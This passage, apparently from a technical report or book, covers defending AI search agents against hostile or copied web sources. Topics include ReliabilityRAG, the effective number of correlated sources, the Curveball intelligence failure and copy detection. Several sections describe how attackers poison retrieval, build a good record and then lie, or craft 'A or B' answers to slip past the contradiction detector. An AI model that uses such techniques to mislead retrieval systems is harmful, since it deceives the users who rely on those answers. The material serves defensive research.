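ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents whose separate answers don't contradict each other, rather than estimating trust from agreement on other questions. It first drops documents that lead to "I don't know". A second model then estimates the probability that two answers conflict, and if it is above 0.5, the system joins their documents with a line in a graph. The main model answers the question from the largest set of documents with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set.

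The system uses search rank only to break ties for the largest set. Shen and colleagues give an example with five documents, two of them hostile, in which the set of documents 1, 2 and 3 ties with the set of documents 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. If the recall pages split five to five, the side with the top search result would win. With six of the operator's pages against four honest ones, rank has no influence, even if all four honest pages rank higher.

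The guarantee for a perfect detector requires an honest majority. The honest documents all agree with each other, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the documents. Any consistent set that contains a hostile document can't contain an honest one, so it must be smaller.

When the detector can make errors, the theorem holds if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the detector's two error rates are low enough. Let m be the number of honest documents, and choose a constant μ between 0 and ½. The chance of finding a false contradiction between two honest answers must be below μ/m, and the chance of missing a contradiction between an honest and a hostile answer must be below roughly ((1 − μ)m − 1)/(e × m), where e ≈ 2.718. The probability that the chosen set includes a hostile document then falls exponentially as the number of documents grows.

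With fifteen documents, three of them hostile, and μ = ¼, the limit on false contradictions is about 2% and the limit on missed ones is just under 25%. The detector gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong. Some of those errors confuse agreement with irrelevance, which is harmless here, so its rate of false contradictions is probably lower than 9%, but it is much less clear whether the rate is below 2%.

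The limits may be stricter than necessary. Shen and colleagues simulated random graphs with 5% false contradictions and 20–40% missed ones. Hostile documents almost never entered a largest set unless they numbered more than about three out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors on different pairs are independent, and an attacker can try to break that assumption. If the true answer is A, a hostile page can make the model answer "A or B". The detector rarely flags a contradiction between that and A, so it misses the contradiction with every honest answer at once. In a test with Mistral-7B, where the hostile document was the top search result, this raised the share of questions on which the document got through from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the main model usually gave the honest documents' answer, A, rather than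 "A or B". A subtler attacker could use a claim that is compatible with the truth but misleading, such as "the regulator recalled one batch as a precaution".

### What ReliabilityRAG achieved

Shen and colleagues tested the method on ten documents per question, one of which contained an injected instruction. These are the percentages of correct answers on RealtimeQA, the set of questions about recent news:

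| Model and method | No attack | First result hostile | Tenth result hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defense | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defense | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG was nearly as accurate as ordinary retrieval, or more accurate. It did especially well on biographies, a weak point of RobustRAG's keyword lists. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG. The writing is better because the final model reads whole documents instead of keywords, but this also puts any hostile document that gets through in the same prompt as the others.

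A hostile tenth result should do less harm than a hostile first result, since rank breaks ties. With Mistral-7B, the tenth did more harm on these questions. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model is influenced more by text near the end of its prompt.

Another experiment replaced the irrelevant documents with rephrased copies of relevant ones, then made several documents hostile at once. When the four lowest-ranked of the ten documents were hostile, Mistral-7B answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and about 26% with RobustRAG.

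### Sampling by search rank

Finding the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict means checking every possible subset. Twenty documents have about a million subsets, which takes milliseconds to check, but checking every subset of fifty is impractical. For long lists, ReliabilityRAG therefore draws small samples and gives high-ranking documents a better chance of selection. The standard setup draws twenty pairs from fifty documents, with each document 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. It then gets an answer from each pair and looks for the largest set of pairs whose answers don't conflict.

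Let η be the hostile documents' share of the total weight. A sample of two contains no hostile document with probability (1 − η)². If η is 0.1, this probability is 81%, and Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the twenty samples will be clean with probability at least 97.86%. The weight formula gives the top result a weight of almost exactly 0.1, so this guarantee should cover an attacker who controls the top result.

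In the experiments, though, a hostile document in first place ended up in the final selection for 61% of the RealtimeQA questions, probably because most search results were useless. On average, only 26% of the documents for a question contained the true answer. If the top result is hostile and most of the others don't address the question, the hostile page has far more than a tenth of the weight among relevant pages. As in a simple vote, a bound that counts irrelevant pages as honest support is too optimistic.

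Accuracy followed the same pattern. Mistral-7B scored 72% on RealtimeQA with a hostile document in last place, the same as without an attack, but 54% with one in first place. When the first result was hostile, it scored 57.5 on biographies with the sampling defense and 67.9 with no defense, so trusting the top result did more harm than good.

Shen and colleagues also report decent accuracy when 40% of fifty documents are hostile. In that test, the attacker held the bottom twenty places, which together carry only 3.7% of the weight. The top seven results carry more than half the weight, so an attacker who took them would control most of the vote with 14% of the documents.

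### Is search rank a sign of reliability?

Shen and colleagues argue for trusting search rank, with the contradiction check as a second layer of protection. This is reasonable for a question like "best-selling sedan in the US", where many established sites compete for the top places. However, their experiments don't test the argument, because they inserted the hostile document at a chosen rank. The results show what happens if a hostile page ranks low, but not how often it will.

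They also did not use Google's own order. The search returned short, often truncated excerpts, so they re-sorted these with a model that scores relevance to the question. An attacker can write a highly relevant excerpt without having any reputation, so a system that sorts its results this way loses much of the protection that the argument relies on.

Search engines also rank a page as a whole, though anyone may have written the text on it. An attacker who edits a highly ranked forum or encyclopedia page can therefore use its rank without having to build a highly ranked page of their own.

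Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that picks the set with the greatest total weight instead of the most documents. If there are ten recall pages and each again weighs 0.9 times as much as the one ranked above it, the top four hold 53% of the weight. Four honest pages can therefore beat the operator's six if they rank highest, which is impossible when all pages count equally. But the operator also wins with only four pages if they rank highest, even when the other six are honest. The variant is worth using only where search engines are better than chance at putting honest pages first, which may be the case for major news but not for obscure supplements.

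### A good record spent on one lie

Any method of weighting sources by their past behavior relies on them continuing to behave the same way. An attacker can make true claims until it has earned a high weight, then make one false claim on the question that matters most.

A standard way to estimate a source's accuracy from a record of t true claims and w false ones is (t + 1)/(t + w + 2). The corresponding weight is ln((t + 1)/(w + 1)). A site with 99 true claims and no false ones has a weight of 4.6, while a source that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If the site now lies, it outvotes five of the less accurate sources. After the lie is discovered, the site's weight falls only to 3.9, so it can still outvote four of them on the next question.

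The 99 true claims may take the attacker almost no effort, because they can be copied from a product label or an encyclopedia. A designer can make a good record harder to build by keeping a separate one for each subject, so that a source that counts capsules correctly earns no trust on safety. Claims that were hard to know at the time should also count for more than claims that anyone could look up. A serious lie should reduce trust in a source more than an innocent mistake does, although the agent then needs some way to tell them apart.

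The Admiralty system can in principle handle a trusted source that lies, because a "completely reliable" source can still send an "improbable" report, graded A5. That works only if the officer judges the report separately from its source. The officers in the 1968 exercise almost always gave matching grades, so a lie from an A source would probably have been graded A1.

A cap on weights limits the damage more reliably. If no source can count for more than two ordinary ones, three ordinary sources can outvote a lying source with a perfect track record. But three ordinary blogs can also outvote the regulator. The designer has to decide whether trusting a liar or overruling the regulator would be worse for the question at hand. For a recalled supplement, I would leave the regulator uncapped and check its notice at the regulator's own address.

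## Why correlated sources count for less

The best weight for a source, ln(p/(1 − p)), assumes that sources err independently. If ten newspapers print the same agency story, adding their ten weights counts the agency ten times, even if the designer has estimated each newspaper's reliability accurately.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If the members err independently and each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of eleven and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

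Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if a single vote separates the two sides. In that case, two correct votes turn a wrong majority into a correct one, and two wrong votes do the reverse. If each voter is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, the first change is 1.5 times as likely as the second, so each added pair makes the majority more likely to be correct.

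Votes are independent here if, once the right answer is known, some members' votes don't help to predict the others'. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how easily this condition fails. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty" will suspect that the courtroom evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. The jurors need not have influenced each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other factors that can make jurors err together, including shared concepts, shared methods and a hot room.

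### A jury that shares its evidence

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. A juror is competent if they usually read the evidence as an ideal observer would. But even an ideal observer can be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal reading of the evidence. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One juror is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), a three-juror majority is right 82% of the time, and no jury does better than 90%. If the jurors were instead independent and each right 74% of the time,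 then by Condorcet's theorem the majority of a large enough jury would be almost certain to be right.

The same limit applies to confidence in the verdict. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous "guilty" vote can't justify more than 90% confidence. A court that requires 95% could never convict, even with ten million jurors. In earlier models, where jurors copied an opinion leader or belonged to a few schools of thought, dependence usually only slowed the approach to certainty.

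Reader agents that all read the same ten pages are like a jury whose members all see the same evidence. Even if their readings are independent given the pages, voting doesn't help when the pages are misleading, because a competent reader of misleading pages is usually wrong. If each of three readers has an 80% chance of drawing the false conclusion the pages support, their majority is wrong about 90% of the time, which is worse than a single reader.

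The Encyclopedia discusses one possible exception, where each voter generates new evidence, as when several doctors run their own tests on a patient. For the supplement, that would mean sending capsules to more laboratories.

### The effective number of sources

Most sources overlap only partly. The effective number of sources, mₑ, puts a figure on the overlap:

mₑ = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here m is the number of sources and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two sources' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

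The formula comes from comparing averages. Suppose each source estimates the supplement's lead content, and its error has variance v. The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. If the errors are correlated, each source shares some error with the other m − 1, and the variance of the average rises to (v/m) × (1 + ρ(m − 1)). The effective number is the number of independent sources whose average would have that variance.

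Ten sources with ρ = 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones. The first five are worth 2.3, so the second five add only 0.4. As the number of sources m increases, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

| Number of sources | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
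| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed how much a decision maker can learn from several dependent sources, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Human experts' judgments are often closely correlated. In a study described in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu), thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sports.

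With a correlation of 0.60, the formula makes the thirteen forecasters equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. That is probably too low, because the formula needs the correlation between errors, and forecasts also correlate when they are right. Similarly, honest web pages about a well-documented fact will nearly all agree, but their agreement alone doesn't show whether they would err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between errors directly for AI models that judge other models' answers. The average was 0.391, at which any number of such judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

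An agent that can read only one more source should sometimes choose a less accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the source it already has. Suppose the agent has one laboratory's figure, with an error variance of 1. Adding a figure from an equally accurate laboratory whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first's reduces the variance of the best combined estimate to 0.90. Adding one from a laboratory with twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors reduces it to 0.67.

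A designer can use the same discount as an approximation for yes-or-no claims. If the prior probability of a recall is 50% and ten sources that are each right 70% of the time all report one, adding their full weights raises the probability to 99.98%. Discounting the total for ρ = 0.3 gives about 91%.

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) identifies another mistake in adding up weights, which is to compare the supporters' total with a fixed threshold. The confidence needed to pass then depends on how many sources the agent consults. Suppose the sources are independent and each right 70% of the time, and the agent accepts any claim with three supporters. It would accept a claim that three sources support and two deny, which justifies 70% confidence, but also a claim that three support and seven deny, which justifies only about 3%.

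### Reports that add no information

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) extends the idea of a Sybil from identities to evidence. An epistemic Sybil is a report that adds no information about the unknown fact beyond the reports the agent has already accepted, whoever wrote it and however original it looks. Formally, I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the unknown fact, Z is the new report, and R is the set of reports already accepted. I is mutual information, which here measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R.

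If two pages repeat the regulator's notice word for word, the second one the agent reads is an epistemic Sybil, even though both publishers are honest. Bara contrasts two groups of analysts who all predict that a company will default. In one group, the first analyst has studied the company's accounts, the second has its banks' payment data and the third has interviewed its suppliers. The analysts in the other group give three different, detailed arguments, but all their information comes from the same credit-rating report.

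AI systems can easily create the second situation themselves, for instance by giving one document to several agents or passing one agent's summary to another. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that everything derived solely from a document, taken together, contains no more information about Θ than the document does. Bara notes, however, that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it using something it learned in training, which adds information the report lacked.

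### Two identical reports, two right answers

A program that has only the reports can't always tell whether one was copied from another or independently supports it. Bara proves this with an example in which a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say it is true.

Suppose two reports support the same claim, and each has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the second report copies the first, it adds no evidence, and the claim still has a 0.7 chance of being true. If the reports are independent, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since the reports agree, the chance that the claim is true is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

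The program receives the same two reports whether the second is a copy or independent, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. Any answer is off by at least 0.072 in one of the cases, and choosing at random doesn't help on average. The program therefore can't both ignore copies and give independent reports their full weight. Knowing exactly how reliable each source is doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the program knows this.

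The result doesn't rule out educated guesses. If half of all pairs of reports were copies, a program that knew this could answer 0.753 and be right on average. But an attacker can change the share of copies, and would concentrate them on the questions where they benefit from a false answer. Similar wording can also be a useful clue to copying, as Bara acknowledges, but it can't be a test that works in every case. The alternative is to use information from outside the reports to trace where they came from, with the methods covered in the next section.

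When a program doesn't know how sources are related, it can combine their numerical estimates using covariance intersection, a cautious method that stays valid whatever the correlation. Because the method is so cautious, its result for a single quantity, such as the lead content, is no more precise than the best individual estimate.

### Reading one document many times

Reports with a common root can together count for more than one report, because two people who read the same long document may each notice something the other missed. Bara models this with two kinds of error. The document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading differs from the document by a further error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m readings has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m.

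More readings of the same document shrink ν²/m, the variance from reading errors, but do not reduce σ², the variance from the document's own error. If a laboratory's sheet gives a lead content that is 0.5 too low, a hundred careful readers will all report a figure that is 0.5 too low. If the readings are exact copies, ν² is zero and even a second reading is useless. If each reading comes from a different document with its own independent error, the variance is (σ² + ν²)/m, which falls toward zero as m grows.

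In this model, the correlation between two readings of one document is ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), the document's share of the total error variance. The effective-number formula is then exact for errors that follow a bell curve. According to Bara, Wu applies the same discount to groups of sources that share an origin. This discount is exact only if the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation.

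Copies of one language model may also make the same reading errors. If γ (gamma) is the correlation between these errors, the variance never falls below σ² + γν². Rewording the prompt or adding more copies can't remove the error they all share.

### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to work out each segment's revenue and add them up. The company's true revenue differed by a random amount from the total the memo implied, so the model could read a memo perfectly and still give a wrong estimate. Because the companies were invented, the model could not rely on facts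 it had learned in training.

In the first experiment, all the reports about a company came from one memo. One program combined them as if they were independent and computed a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports, it contained the true revenue in only 26.3%, and the typical error was about 5.5 times the program's estimate. A second program corrected for the shared memo, and the share of its ranges that contained the true revenue stayed between 85% and 94%.

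Bara next kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, the naive program's range contained the truth 40.0% of the time, and the informed program's 86.0%. The gap narrowed as Bara added memos. When each report had its own memo, both programs scored 92.7%. The naive program's low score was therefore due to the shared memo rather than the number of reports.

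The informed program still fell short of 95% because it treated the errors in repeated readings as independent. If they were, going from one reading to 32 would have cut the variance of the average by about 65%, but the variance fell by 18%. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors, γ, at 0.719 from a separate set of 100 companies. With this and the other estimates, the effective-number formula shows that 32 readings of one memo are worth about 1.2 readings of separate memos.

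A third program that allowed for γ scored between 94.0% and 95.3% throughout. This result is weaker evidence than the first two experiments because Bara decided to test the program only after seeing the simpler correction fail. However, the estimate of γ came from separate data.

Bara used one small model, in the class of Anthropic's Haiku, on one kind of invented document. Many of the reading errors were arithmetic mistakes, which the best models of late 2026 would rarely make on a task this simple. With those models, 32 readings would add even less, because fewer reading errors make ν² smaller and the readings closer to exact copies. But real web pages are ambiguous in ways that these memos weren't, so the figure of 1.2 shouldn't be applied to them.

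### Similar wording and shared ancestry

Many systems try to remove duplicates by comparing texts. Bara tested a program that grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group as one source. The program received four reports on each of 200 companies, with revenue estimates and explanations based either on one memo or on four. Bara then replaced the explanations with ready-made text that was similar in some conditions and varied in others, but left the revenue estimates unchanged.

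Changing the wording moved the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four moved it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara also tried every similarity cut-off, and at each one the program either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo. Varied wording on reports from a single memo made the program overconfident, and its 95% range contained the truth 12.5 percentage points less often than with similar wording.

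The test was deliberately artificial. The ready-made explanations contained nothing from the memos, so their text gave the program no clue to ancestry. Ordinary copies often keep a distinctive phrase, an odd rounding or an error from the original. The experiment shows what happens after someone removes all such traces, and the operator of the six "safe" sites could have a language model remove them cheaply.

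### Average correlation and the worst case

An average correlation doesn't reveal whether one party controls enough sources to decide the answer. The ten recall pages have four roots, with six, two, one and one pages. Suppose that pages with the same root always err together and that different roots err independently. Of the 45 possible pairs of pages, 16 share a root, so the average ρ is 0.36 and the effective number is 2.4. (It is below four because a simple average gives the operator six-tenths of the weight. Averaging within each root first, and then across the roots, brings it back to four.)

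Suppose ten other pages have three roots, which account for five, four and one pages. Again 16 pairs share a root, so the effective number is still 2.4. But an attacker would need to control at least two roots to win a majority vote here, because no root has six pages, whereas one root was enough in the recall example.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) defines the "structural epistemic cut" as the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough voters to decide the outcome. Suppose five AI reviewers vote on a change to a computer system, three approvals are enough, and three of the reviewers read the same out-of-date monitoring data. The cut is one, because that single fault reaches enough reviewers to decide the vote, and it can stay at one however many reviewers are added.

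Adding voters without raising the number of approvals required never increases the cut, because any group that could decide the outcome before still can. To increase it, a designer has to change the threshold or replace some of the shared sources. The calculated cut also depends on which faults the designer has listed, as with Malkhi and Reiter's sets of servers that fail together. If two reviewers must both approve and they use separate data services, the calculated cut is two, but it falls to one when someone discovers that both services read the same database. The cut may understate fault tolerance because it counts every voter that a fault reaches, including those who might notice the error.

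Honest sources can also fail together by accident. Suppose ten honest sources are each wrong about a recall 10% of the time. If they err independently, six or more are wrong only about 0.015% of the time. If they all repeat one agency story, all ten are wrong 10% of the time. An average of one source is wrong in both cases, but a wrong majority is hundreds of times more likely when the sources share a story.

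*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore uses two allowances, the familiar f for hostile participants and e for honest participants that endorse the same false claim. The designer accepts a small risk that more than e honest participants will do so, and e is the smallest number that keeps the probability within that limit. A quorum has to be larger than f + e. If the designer accepts a 1% risk, e is four for the ten independent sources. With two hostile sources added, a quorum of seven out of twelve is enough. For the ten sources that repeat one story, e is ten, so no quorum of the twelve is safe.

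An average can also hide the decisions in which one vote matters. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a few tests. The effective number of votes didn't measurably change. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the 16% of programs where the models had split four to three, but didn't change on the rest, because one vote can't overturn a larger majority. The test results alone were more accurate than any combination of tests and panel that Shu reports for this data, so the improvement came from better evidence, with no sign that the voters had become more independent.

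When sources are honest but overlap, an agent needs their average correlation to decide how confident to be. It can't rely on that figure against an attacker, who can establish a low ρ in advance as easily as a good record. The operator's six sites could disagree about packaging and prices for a year, then all call the supplement safe. Checking only the worst case can make the agent too strict. If a designer treats any shared background as a common fault, almost every set of sources will have a cut of one, and the agent will never accept anything.

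For the supplement, an agent that knew the roots could do both calculations. Three roots, the regulator, the hospital and the laboratory, report a recall, and the operator denies it. If the errors of the three have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 1.9 independent sources, still more than the operator's one. The recall reports would also still outnumber the denial if any one of the four roots were hostile and had to be discounted. But if the regulator acted only on the hospital's cases, the two share a single root, and the count falls to two to one, a lead that one hostile root could account for.

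## Tracing claims to a common origin

The recall reports win three to one only if the agent knows that the ten pages come from four original sources, but it starts with only the pages' addresses and texts. Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, which they call circular reporting, when a report reaches them by two routes, or returns to the agency that first issued it, and looks like confirmation. The same thing happens on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy as examples of false stories that spread across many sources.

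### A hundred reports from one man

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. The change rested largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, wouldn't let the Americans do so, and passed what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

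Nobody took responsibility for checking Curveball. The DIA branch that handled the reports saw its job as passing them on and left validation to the analysts, who could judge only whether the story was plausible and consistent. A CIA division chief heard from the foreign intelligence service that Curveball might be a fabricator, but didn't think this mattered much because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

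The October estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. They were Curveball and three others, who supplied one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts started using it again in July. Another took back his story a year after the estimate.

Some of the corroboration also didn't bear on the claim that mattered. Analysts had confirmed that certain buildings were where Curveball said they were. One CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been there, and added that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. An agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed the manufacturer's address given on one of the operator's pages and therefore trusted the operator's page about the recall.

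Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims about mobile factories to the United Nations in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the factories had existed. Curveball said he had witnessed a fatal accident at one, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, concluded that he had made the story up, and withdrew his reports.

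Counting roots would have solved only part of this problem. It would have reduced about 100 reports to one root and shown policymakers how little evidence supported the judgment. But the other three informants would still have counted as three more roots, and four roots in favor with none against looks convincing. The agencies also needed to check each root and stop counting any they knew to be bad.

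### What US sourcing rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). Analysts must describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the information, its motives and possible deception. They must also separate information from assumptions and assess plausible alternative explanations.

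Under a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), analysts should cite "the most original source" that gives the information in a usable form. For the supplement, that means the regulator's notice instead of a page that repeats it. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which are most important to the main judgments and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An honest summary in 2002 would have shown that nearly all the reporting on mobile factories came from one man.

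Neither directive gives a test for meaningful corroboration, so analysts must judge whether two sources are independent. The record-keeping rules are more concrete, and an agent could follow them easily. ICD 206 requires an agency that cites something changeable, such as a web page, to keep a copy for at least a year. Every citation also needs an identifier that leads to exactly one source.

ODNI has a specification for machine-readable citations, partly so that agencies can see where their information ends up. An agent that stores its conclusions needs to link each one to its sources in the same way. If it later learns that a source is a fabricator, it can find every conclusion that relied on that source, which the DIA's 2002 notice about a fabricator didn't allow anyone to do.

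Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. Citing a chatbot's answer as corroboration is risky because the answer may paraphrase a page that the analyst has already counted.

### One hostile origin as a hypothesis

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, designed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The analyst makes a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, marks which items conflict with which hypotheses, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

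For an agent, the useful step is to include "one hostile origin" among the hypotheses. Suppose it finds the supplement on the regulator's own recall list, and discovers that all six "safe" pages appeared after the recall:

| Evidence | Safe, and the six pages are independent | Recalled, and the six pages are out of date | Recalled, and one party wrote all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pages say "safe" | Fits | Fits | Fits |
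| The regulator lists a recall | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| All six appeared after the recall | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

The six pages fit every hypothesis, so they don't help the agent choose one. A careless analyst could still give each page its own row in the table, which would make one operator's pages look like six separate pieces of evidence. The method makes this mistake more likely because the analyst assesses items one at a time, so pages from the same operator have to be grouped before the assessment begins.

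Even a small suspicion that claims share an origin should change the agent's confidence a lot. Suppose a recall is as likely as not, and six pages that are each right 70% of the time all say "safe". If the pages are independent, "safe" is 99.4% likely. If there is a 5% chance that one party wrote all six and would have said "safe" whatever the truth, the probability falls to 76%.

If twenty pages agree instead of six, confidence falls to about 50%. Twenty independent pages that are each wrong 30% of the time would almost never all agree, but a single author can always make twenty pages match. Unanimity is less suspicious when honest sources are very accurate. If each is right 95% of the time, six unanimous pages still justify 94% confidence.

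Experiments on the full method have been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in it with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate, and their probabilities were more consistent with each other. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to do a similar task with or without the method. Those who used it were less likely to take account of how common each possibility was to begin with.

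Earlier tests used numerical evidence that participants could treat as perfectly accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) instead used reports that varied in source reliability and content credibility, which is closer to real intelligence work. The method still gave no advantage. An agent should therefore borrow the method's list of hypotheses but calculate probabilities, as described above, instead of counting marks in a table.

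### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

If two pages give the same wrong batch number for a supplement, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third page. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Agreement on the correct number is weaker evidence of copying, because each page could have got it independently.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives formulas for the probability that two sources agree, with and without copying. In these formulas, ε is the probability that a source gets a value wrong, n is the number of possible wrong values (not the number of sources), and c is the share of its values that a copier copies. Two independent sources both give the true value with probability (1 − ε)², and the same false value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other,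 the probability of a shared false value rises to cε + (1 − c)ε²/n, because the copier usually inherits the error.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the probabilities are:

| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40.2 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

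Suppose an agent compares two pages on ten facts, starting with a 20% probability of copying. If the pages agree on nine true values and differ on the tenth, the probability stays at about 20%. If they agree on ten true values, it rises to 61%. If they agree on nine true values and share an error on the tenth, it rises to 98%.

The formula works much less well on the most important claim in the recall example, whether the product is "safe" or "recalled". That claim has only one possible wrong answer (n = 1), so a shared error multiplies the odds by just 4.2. The agent needs to compare details such as names, dates and quantities. Common mistakes are also weaker evidence, since many honest pages may repeat an ingredient list that was correct last year.

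To detect copying, the agent also needs to know which values are false, which in turn depends on detecting copying. Dong and colleagues solve this by repeating three steps. Their program estimates which sources are copying, reduces the copiers' votes, and picks the winning values, then uses those values to estimate copying again.

In a small example, five sources list where five researchers work. Only the first source gets everything right, and two of the others copy from a third, adding some mistakes of their own. A simple majority vote gets three researchers wrong. The program first assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the two independent sources, because they agree on three researchers. Once it accepts those three answers as true, that probability drops to 0.18, while the probability for the real copiers stays above 0.95. It then gets four researchers right, and all five if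 it also estimates each source's accuracy.

The method also helped on real data from 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books. A simple vote found the right authors 71% of the time when checked against the covers of 100 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and adding estimates of accuracy and the similarity of names raised it to 89%. A simple vote among just the ten bookstores that others copied most was right only 58% of the time.

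Dong and colleagues also simulated adding deliberate liars to a set of 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. If the liars copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't overturn a single true value. But four could overturn one if they made no errors elsewhere and copied only 80% of their values, because they then looked like accurate sources that happened to agree. Overturning five true values at once took more than 700 liars of this kind. Copy detection therefore makes it much harder to falsify many values at once, but does little against a careful attacker who wants to falsify only one.

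### A model that groups citations by root

A language model can look for signs of a common origin in ordinary prose, which may not contain a list of values to compare. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether the sources an agent cites for its main claim trace back to at least two separate origins.

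The first analysis covered 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), several cited addresses led back to a single origin. A system that checks only whether an answer is correct or has citations would have approved those 85 answers.

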